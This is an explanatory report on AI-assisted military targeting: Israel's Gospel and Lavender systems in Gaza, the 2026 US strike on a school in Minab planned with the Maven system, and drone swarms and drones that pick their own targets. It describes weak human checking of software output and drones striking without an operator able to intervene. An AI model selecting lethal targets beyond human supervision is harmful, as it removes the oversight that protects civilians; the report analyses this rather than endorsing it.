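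Designers can also change what the screen shows. Clinical researchers have had some success with attaching updated confidence levels to a program's advice, or giving users information instead of a recommendation. Explanations are less dependable. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that oversimplified or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs made users examine the evidence and check the answer independently. A targeting system designed this way would show the officer the original video or intercept as well as the program's account of it.

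Another option is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. The aircraft experiments did this and found low rates of following wrong advice, but they had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order mattered. The method also takes time, because officers have to do the analysis that the software was meant to spare them. And people who have recorded a wrong answer may stick to it when the machine is right.

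Supervisors could also plant known errors among the machine's outputs and see who catches them. Airport security software does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Lyell and Coiera's finding about accurate aids is a reason to expect this to work, because operators who regularly find errors have a reason to keep looking. But a planted target that wasn't removed from a live system could lead to a real strike, much as test data set off NORAD's alarm in November 1979.

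Exercises are a safer place to plant errors. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage automation bias because they control how they train their people and test their equipment. They have not always used that control. For example, the Patriot crews of 2003 had trained without false alarms.

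## Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

During the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers used software to suggest buildings to bomb and to find people who might belong to armed groups. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Anonymous officers and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have given conflicting accounts of how carefully anyone checked the software's output.

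### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) combines intelligence from many sources and suggests buildings that militants may be using. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said the army had at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day during the 2021 campaign. Intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) said the air force still ran out of targets of military value within three weeks in both 2014 and 2021. In 2023 the IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days, about three and a half times the daily rate of the 2014 war.

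Lavender is a program for identifying suspected militants. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe its method as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on some confirmed militants and on everyone else, without marking which of the others are civilians. The program then scores nearly every resident from 1 to 100 on their similarity to the known militants. The army sets a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. A high score could belong to an undiscovered militant or to a civilian with similar habits, and only a separate check can show which.

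Where's Daddy tracks people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home.

| System | Output | What officers did next, according to anonymous sources | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Suggested buildings | Looked over each target, often briefly | An analyst examines each suggestion independently and an authorised officer approves it |
| Lavender | A score for each person | Checked that the person was male | It is a database, and an entry alone cannot make anyone a target |
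| Where's Daddy | An alert that a listed person is at home | Marked the house for bombing | Its published account covers only the other two systems |

In the targeting cycle, Lavender's scores helped identify and nominate people as targets, and the Gospel's suggestions did the same for buildings. Where's Daddy helped determine when and where to strike.

### The account of April 2024

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The investigation relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

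The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and judged that it had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., described spending about 20 seconds on each name to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. At its peak, the list contained 37,000 people.

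Officers also said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, though the limit changed over time and at one point fell to five. They said the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander, and that it used unguided bombs on junior militants' homes to save more expensive bombs. Sometimes the bombs hit a house when the target wasn't there, according to a part of the investigation quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

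The officers' accounts differ on timing. One officer, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the army added everyone on Lavender's list to the tracking systems a few weeks into the war, as ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of this bombing came before officers had permission to adopt the list automatically.

### The military's denial

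The IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to break international law. In its published account, last updated in October 2026, it says that an analyst must identify every target, a commander decides on the strike, and each strike requires its own assessment of civilian harm. Two Israeli legal scholars, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also say that a more careful review follows the software's output, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

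Much of the IDF's account describes what its rules require, which does not show what officers did in October 2023. Earlier statements by Israeli officers support part of Abraham's report. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an army data-science centre described a system that did more than a database does. It found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and his team ranked the results and chose a threshold. But he stressed that people made the decisions, and nothing he said shows that officers skipped checks. The evidence that Israel had a scoring system is therefore fairly strong, while the claims of 20-second checks and a 10 percent error rate rest on anonymous testimony.

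In December 2024 The Washington Post published an investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024). According to Ynetnews, the investigation found that when the army began to run short of targets, it used the Gospel to generate hundreds more, which kept up the pace of airstrikes. The Jerusalem Post reports that the investigation also described an internal audit of software that processed intercepted conversations. Hamas members often used "batikh", Arabic for "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from references to the fruit. This is evidence of errors in data that targeting could depend on, though it too comes from unnamed people. The IDF replied that its tools had reduced harm to civilians.

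More testimony has since appeared in *Naza*, a documentary by Rachel Szor and Abraham based on soldiers' accounts, which won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026. Abraham also wrote the Lavender report, so the film is not fully independent confirmation.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, the program wrongly listed 3,700 people. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* called this share a "10% false positive rate", but in statistics that term means the share of all civilians whom the program wrongly flags. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and Israel estimated that about 30,000 of them belonged to Hamas. Flagging 10 percent of the other 2.27 million would have put 227,000 civilians on the list, about six times the total number of people on it.

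On the reported figures, about one person in ten on Lavender's list was not a militant, which is the error rate an officer needs to know before approving a strike. The share of all civilians wrongly flagged was much lower, about one in 600, so a spokesman could truthfully say that the program cleared more than 99.8 percent of civilians. The rate among adult civilian men would be several times higher than one in 600, since men probably made up most of the list.

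The reported figures seem inconsistent. If 90 percent of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, more than the estimated membership of Hamas. It also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, but it would still have had to identify nearly everyone in both organisations. That seems unlikely, because B. said the army had not known who the junior militants were. Either the error rate for the full list was higher than 10 percent, or the army counted many people who were not fighters.

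The sample check does not rule out either possibility. The sample was large enough, since with 40 errors in a sample of 400, the true error rate would probably be between 7 and 13 percent. But staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A program trained on their communications would be more likely to flag other civilians who communicated in the same way, and reviewers who used a similarly loose definition of affiliation would count some of them as correct.

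### Lowering the threshold

The sample also says little about lists made at other thresholds. The figures below are invented, but they show what typically happens in a population of 2.3 million with 30,000 militants:

| Minimum score | Militants listed | Civilians listed | Share of list that is wrong | Share of all civilians listed | Militants missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.04% | 21,000 |
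| 80 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 28% | 0.3% | 12,000 |
| 70 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50% | 1.1% | 5,000 |

Lowering the minimum score from 90 to 80 adds 15,000 names, 6,000 of them civilians. Lowering it to 70 adds another 25,000, 18,000 of them civilians. The share of civilians is higher among the added names because the program has already listed the people who most resemble known militants. An army that measured a 10 percent error rate at 90 and assumed the same rate at 80 would expect 2,500 mistakes on its list but have 7,000, even though the program had not changed.

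But a high threshold also misses most of the militants. Commanders, not the software, have to decide how to weigh those misses against wrongly listed civilians.

B. said commanders kept demanding more targets, and that the army "attacked at a lower threshold" on days when too few people scored high enough. At the lower threshold, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. If this is accurate, the army accepted weaker evidence when it ran short of targets.

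Errors could also arise after scoring. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants passing their phones to relatives or other men, whom the army then bombed at home. Suppose the name is right 90 percent of the time, the phone is still with that person 90 percent of the time, and the person is still at home when the bomb falls 90 percent of the time. If these are independent, the strike hits the intended militant about 73 percent of the time. The last two figures are invented, but checking only a sample of names would not reveal that a phone had changed hands or that the person had left home.

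### Software, checking or policy

A wrongful strike could result from false machine output, from people failing to check it, or from a policy that accepted the errors. All three can apply to the same strike, but the evidence for each differs.

Abraham's sources described several kinds of false output, including confusion between people with the same name. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF says its tools make errors less likely. This could be true when an analyst uses Lavender to find relevant files and then reads them, even if the same program leads to many errors when officers adopt its list without checking it.

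The evidence that people failed to check the systems' output comes mainly from the anonymous officers. They knew about the errors and said the army had told them to treat the output almost as an order, so automation bias alone does not explain what they describe. Even soldiers as wary of targeting software as those in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments could follow an instruction not to check its output.

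Lack of time does not fully explain the short checks either. B. checked dozens of names a day, and at 20 seconds each, 60 names take only 20 minutes. 200 analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in under three weeks. The analysts would have had other work, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests the army chose how much checking to do. One officer defended that choice, saying it was not worth spending staff time on junior militants in a war.

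The policy explanation has the most support from named officials. On 9 October 2023 the IDF's spokesman said "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff said it had stopped firing small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". By the IDF's count, half the targets in the first five days were what it called power targets, such as residential towers and public buildings. A more accurate Lavender would not have prevented these strikes, which intelligence sources told +972 Magazine were meant to put pressure on Hamas through the population.

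David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules". He also cautioned that Israel had not given outsiders independent access to its systems, so he was judging them without that access.

Simple arithmetic supports him. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army struck 1,000 such houses and had wrongly listed 10 percent of its targets, it would kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians, including the 100 wrongly listed people. Cancelling every mistaken strike would reduce civilian deaths by about 11 percent, to 9,000. A limit of five civilians per strike would rule out all 1,000 strikes.

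But the argument leaves out how the software made it possible to carry out the policy. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972 Magazine, repeats an Israeli press account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The head of the army reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." Ben Daniel argues that political leaders wanted destruction on a huge scale, and that AI supplied enough targets to carry it out and made each strike look legally defensible.

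Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a related danger that exists even when the software is accurate and its users mean well. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but do not require them to, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or process every target. Software that proposes 50 targets a day removes much of this limit, and can lead to far more destruction even if every target is lawful. Shereshevsky suggests that strikes proposed with such software could be presumed illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowed only against high-value targets. Either rule would apply however accurate the software was.

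Nobody knows how much less destruction there would have been without the software, and Shereshevsky treats this as an open question. The early bombing suggests that the policy could do great harm without automatic use of Lavender's list. By the fourteenth day, around when the army reportedly approved automatic use, people in Gaza had counted the bodies of 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. During those two weeks, however, officers already had the Gospel and used Lavender as an aid.

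The later death toll cannot settle the question because it does not show which deaths came from strikes that software had proposed. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 the month before. To settle the question, investigators would need the army's records of each threshold change, what the officer approving each strike opened and for how long, and whom the strike killed.

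## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about a decade, but American databases still listed the site as military. Staff had planned the day's strikes with the help of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support tool, and accounts differ on how much it contributed to the error.

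### The Maven Smart System

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of drone video. Google did early work on it but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from employees, and the software company Palantir took over, according to Defense One (2026).

The current system does more than search video. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, using satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. The program can suggest targets, rank them, and recommend how to hit each one, including the munitions and fuel to use. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the program against Iran to identify the most important targets and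 help choose weapons.

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is one component of Maven. The military kept using Claude during the war despite a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which a later section covers. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude was widely used in Iran but did not draw up target lists.

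That source had an interest in saying so, but the smaller role seems more likely. The Decoder was repeating earlier reports, and its figure matches the number of targets that American forces hit that day, so somebody may have credited Claude with the output of the whole system. Summaries can also do harm, because a model summarising an out-of-date file would probably repeat its label, though nobody has reported that Claude handled the file on Minab.

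The earlier comparison, in which 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003, shows roughly how much labour Maven saves, but not how well either group checked its targets. Some of the 2,000 presumably looked at individual targets, which gave them chances to notice a mistake.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Project Maven has spared civilians, which supporters also expect the software to do. During a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm workers died and a third lost an arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about who was inside. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

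According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures have little bearing on Minab, where the building was easy to see and the mistake was in how it was classified in the database.

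### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

Planners had found some of these targets before that day. The compound in Minab was probably what the military calls a deliberate target, one that analysts choose in advance. Albergotti's sources said it had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. People would normally have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

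Nobody has said how many reviewers there were. Forty people working 12 hours a day for two days could have spent nearly an hour on each of 1,000 targets, which is enough to compare a new satellite photograph with an old one. Ten people would have had about 14 minutes per target. A basic check was therefore possible only if commanders assigned enough people to it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, reports that the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February and that staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

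A large number of strikes also makes rare errors likely. Suppose that one listed target in 1,000 is really a school or a clinic. The chance of hitting at least one is then about 10 percent on a day with 100 strikes, and about 63 percent on a day with 1,000.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Bloomberg's September investigation relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Together with work on satellite images by the New York Times, which Futurism describes, and by Amnesty International, in *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), it allows a fairly full chronology:

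| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes and records them in a tool with no link to the target database |
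| 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cuts the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff |
| December 2025 | A satellite image shows people in front of the school |
| Late February 2026 | Staff use Maven to build and vet target lists; no civilian-harm specialist reviews the site |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the official target database, MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, according to The Decoder. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the 2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The entry for Minab described an Iranian naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

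The United States had the correct information for almost seven years, in the analyst's note of 2019. A US official told the Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, that the note was never widely enough known among intelligence and military staffs, so the people developing targets did not know that the building was a school. During NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, officers saw evidence contradicting the alarm within a minute because the sensors fed their displays directly, whereas the evidence about Minab was in a system that the planners had no reason to open.

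Two later checks could still have caught the error. One is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. American procedure makes it optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could hardly find people for it in 2017.

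The other check was a review by specialists in civilian harm. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the number of these specialists by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the office responsible, said the cuts also stopped updates to the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

The cuts probably removed a real chance to save the school, because these specialists look for signs of civilian life and the playground was visible from space. The cuts do not explain why the error lasted so long. Congress directed the Pentagon to set up the civilian-protection office only in late 2022, and the wrong entry remained uncorrected during the two years when the office was fully staffed. Bryant himself said everyone knew the no-strike list was out of date.

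### The strike and its victims

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a school day. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. A satellite image from 10:23 shows the school still standing. One father fetched his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. Ten minutes after leaving with his son, he heard the explosions.

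Most accounts say two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) reports three hitting the compound as a whole. Both boys and girls attended the school, though early reports often called it a girls' school.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026) records at least 157 deaths and told the Associated Press that the total could reach 168. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) includes a figure from a UN fact-finding mission. The higher early figures come from an NPR story carried by OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer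 (2026).

| Who reports it | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 of them children |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 identified by name: 123 children and 34 adults |
| NPR, March | At least 165 | |
| Iranian state media | 168 | About 150 on the day after the strike |
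| Washington Post, citing Iranian state media, March | At least 175 | |

The most likely death toll is 156 or 157, because that count is based on identifying individual victims. The prosecutor also had no obvious reason to understate the toll, since Iran's government had made the higher figure of 168 a national symbol. Iran's footballers wore the number on pins at the World Cup, and its negotiators used it in their team's name.

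### An inquiry nobody has published

President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had hit the school. The next day the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. ProPublica reported that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and thought outdated targeting data might be the cause.

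A general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. Members of Congress said he submitted a first version in April and Central Command had kept it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. CNN also reported in July that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

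Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Cooper told Congress in May that the school was "on an active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base" and that this made the case "more complex than the average strike". The Associated Press agrees that the school and the base shared an outer wall, but Amnesty International's images show another wall between them.

The UN mission concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It rejected the explanation, which Cooper's description could suggest, that the missiles were aimed at the base and the school was caught in the blast. An aim point on the building is much more consistent with a wrong database entry than with a stray missile. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had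 committed a war crime, but the State Department dismissed this finding.

American sources do not agree on what the planners thought the building was. One person told the Washington Post that it was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether the missiles had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. Publishing the report could settle this, which matters because a program checking for inconsistencies would have found more to flag if the building had different labels in different databases.

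### People or software

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts for failing to notice changes in satellite images, and for missing public information about the school or not entering it in the database. Albergotti adds that software would probably not have made this mistake, since a program can compare old and new images of every site on a list, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

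Such errors can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and with the 2021 Kabul strike.

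Bloomberg's sources said software played a larger part. According to them, Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day and had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. They also blamed old intelligence, old images and the staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI therefore goes further than the investigation it summarises.

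Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir is right about the data, since the false label came from a government database and Maven passed it on. Whether Maven should have detected the false label depends on what the Pentagon had asked for and what Palantir had told its users, and neither has published that information.

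The two accounts are compatible on most points, because Albergotti's sources were explaining where the false information came from and Bloomberg's were also explaining why nobody caught it. They differ on the final review. Bloomberg's sources are the better guide there, because they had worked on the inquiry and described what happened in this case, while Albergotti's described how reviewers normally go over targets in the last two days. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and officials at a command under investigation might prefer to share the blame with a contractor's software.

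It would help to know what Maven displayed and what staff did next. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that in March a military spokesperson, asked about airstrikes, said the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular ones. If that is true, investigators had to rely partly on what staff remembered, and the experiments with pilots described earlier suggest that people often misremember what they checked. If Maven does keep a record of its recommendations, the Pentagon could count how many were wrong, in Minab and elsewhere.

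The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and none of these accounts contradicts him. That person apparently had a recommendation and a database entry that agreed because the recommendation came from the entry.

### Waiting for a warning

Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. If they left the entry unchecked for that reason, they made an error of omission, like the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit who missed events that their automated aid did not alert them to.

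Skitka's aid was built to announce events and occasionally missed one. But Palantir added the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target only after the strike, so Maven may not have had this function in February. If the function was missing, staff would have been relying on Maven for a warning it could not give.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 listed targets are out of date. If Maven catches nine in ten outdated entries, one gets through without a warning. If it does not check for them, all ten get through. An officer reviewing a single target could not tell whether Maven was checking, because most targets would carry no warning in either case. Someone looking at the whole list might have noticed that it contained no such warnings and asked why.

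Albergotti's account suggests a second gap. Image-comparison software could have found the new walls, but it was apparently used only when a human reviewer noticed something odd and sent the target for further examination. If both accounts are right, the reviewers were waiting for software to flag a problem, but the software best able to do so was run only if a reviewer already suspected one.

Accepting Maven's recommendation of the school would also be an error of commission. The two errors are hard to separate here because the same officers may have made both. Identifying the omission is more useful for preventing a repetition, because staff who were told that Maven did not check the age of its data would have known to check it themselves. A general warning to distrust Maven's recommendations would not have helped them decide which of 1,000 to doubt.

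### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir says the new functions can find errors "that human review missed". The military has also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets and updating information about them before a strike.

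The most promising change is that planners now use more open-source information, such as public websites and maps. A program that only compared entries within the military's own databases might have found that they agreed about Minab, because the same error could have been copied from one entry to another. The school's website and the business listing came from people with no connection to the DIA. Public sources can also mislead planners, since a small clinic may have no website and an enemy could invent a school online to protect a barracks. But a false listing would normally only delay an attack while someone looked at a photograph, which is less harmful than bombing a school that planners missed.

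The new warnings will help only if people have time to act on them. Suppose that Maven now flags nine of the ten outdated entries in the earlier example and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. Reviewers would have about 59 flagged targets, only nine of them outdated. At an hour each, five people could examine them all in a day. But a commander who wanted to keep up the pace could let officers dismiss each flag in seconds, on the grounds that most flags are false. One outdated target would still have no flag, and officers would have more reason than before to trust unflagged targets.

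Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the official databases by itself. An analyst who sees a warning about a school can take the school off that day's target list, but unless somebody also changes the entry in MIDB, the building stays listed as a military site for every other command and program that uses the database. The 2019 note failed in the same way, because the analyst who wrote it recorded a correct finding in one system while the planners relied on another.

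## Drone swarms and the limits of supervising them

The staff who planned the Minab strike worked from a list of targets drawn up in advance. Drones in a swarm can find targets as they fly, so a person may have to review those targets during the attack, as dozens of drones propose them. Armed forces have demonstrated such swarms much more often than they have used them in combat, and most of the evidence about supervision comes from exercises, laboratory studies and simple calculations.

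### How a swarm works

A hundred drones in the air at once are not necessarily a swarm. If each has its own pilot or flies a fixed route, as in a light show, losing one doesn't change what the others do.

Drones in a swarm have to share information and divide up tasks. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a swarm built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When its commander orders a building search, a program picks vehicles that are close enough and carry the right cameras. If one drone's battery runs low, another takes over. The vehicles report what they find over a shared network, so one vehicle's discovery can change the others' orders.

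A swarm can also behave in ways that no single vehicle's program describes. In a standard flocking simulation, each drone stays near its neighbours without crowding them and matches their speed and direction. The drones form a flock, split around obstacles and join up again, although no rule describes the flock as a whole. The group can survive the loss of many members, but engineers cannot learn how it will behave by testing one drone. The group also takes time to settle after an order, and an operator who sends a correction too early may break it apart.

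### What is in use and what is still a demonstration

The swarms used in combat so far have been small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Ukrainian forces also already use separate software that lets single drones recognise targets by themselves, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026). It is used in cheap loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to hit.

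Russia has apparently gone further with single drones. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the investigators found a small commercial computer and unencrypted object-recognition software. Staples's *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) adds that they found no antenna and that the software was searching for propane tanks.

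The investigators belong to one side in the war, but readable code and a missing antenna are fairly strong evidence. Even so, the headlines overstate what the software did, because people had sent the drone to the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there.

Sweden's test in January 2026, which the press reported in September, also used one drone. It detected several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and struck it. People had set the limits of the mission, a pilot stood by, and the data link worked throughout, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn, as Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The test showed that a small drone can choose a target without help, but not that it can do so safely when nobody can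 intervene.

One operator authorised three drones to strike three targets at a range in Florida on 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which relies on the manufacturer's account. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes an exercise on Salisbury Plain in England in which swarms programmed by Australian, British and American soldiers picked out targets in woodland. A company in another British demonstration told the defence publisher Janes that the ambition was to move from one controller per drone to "one to many".

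There is less public evidence about China. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 it showed drones launching from tubes on a truck. Launching many drones and keeping them in formation are achievements, but they are little evidence that the drones can find the right targets while an enemy is trying to stop them.

The Pentagon cited competition with China as the reason for Replicator, its initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) quotes experts as saying that faster machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors.

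The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The command will promote robotic systems across all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

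Setting up such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and win "the cost exchange", spending less on each attack or defence than the enemy does. The mission statement sets no limit on how many drones one person may supervise.

### The Libya report

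Many accounts date the first autonomous killing to Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described attacks on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, among the weapons involved. The panel said the drone could attack without a data link to its operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

The panel described what the weapon could do, but it did not establish which mode anyone had used or attribute a particular death to an autonomous attack. Newspapers nevertheless reported the episode as the first time a drone had hunted people down by itself. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in denying the story, although it had advertised the drone's autonomous features to customers.

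Outsiders cannot settle the question without flight records or a recovered drone. The Zaporizhzhia strike is better documented because investigators had the drone's software.

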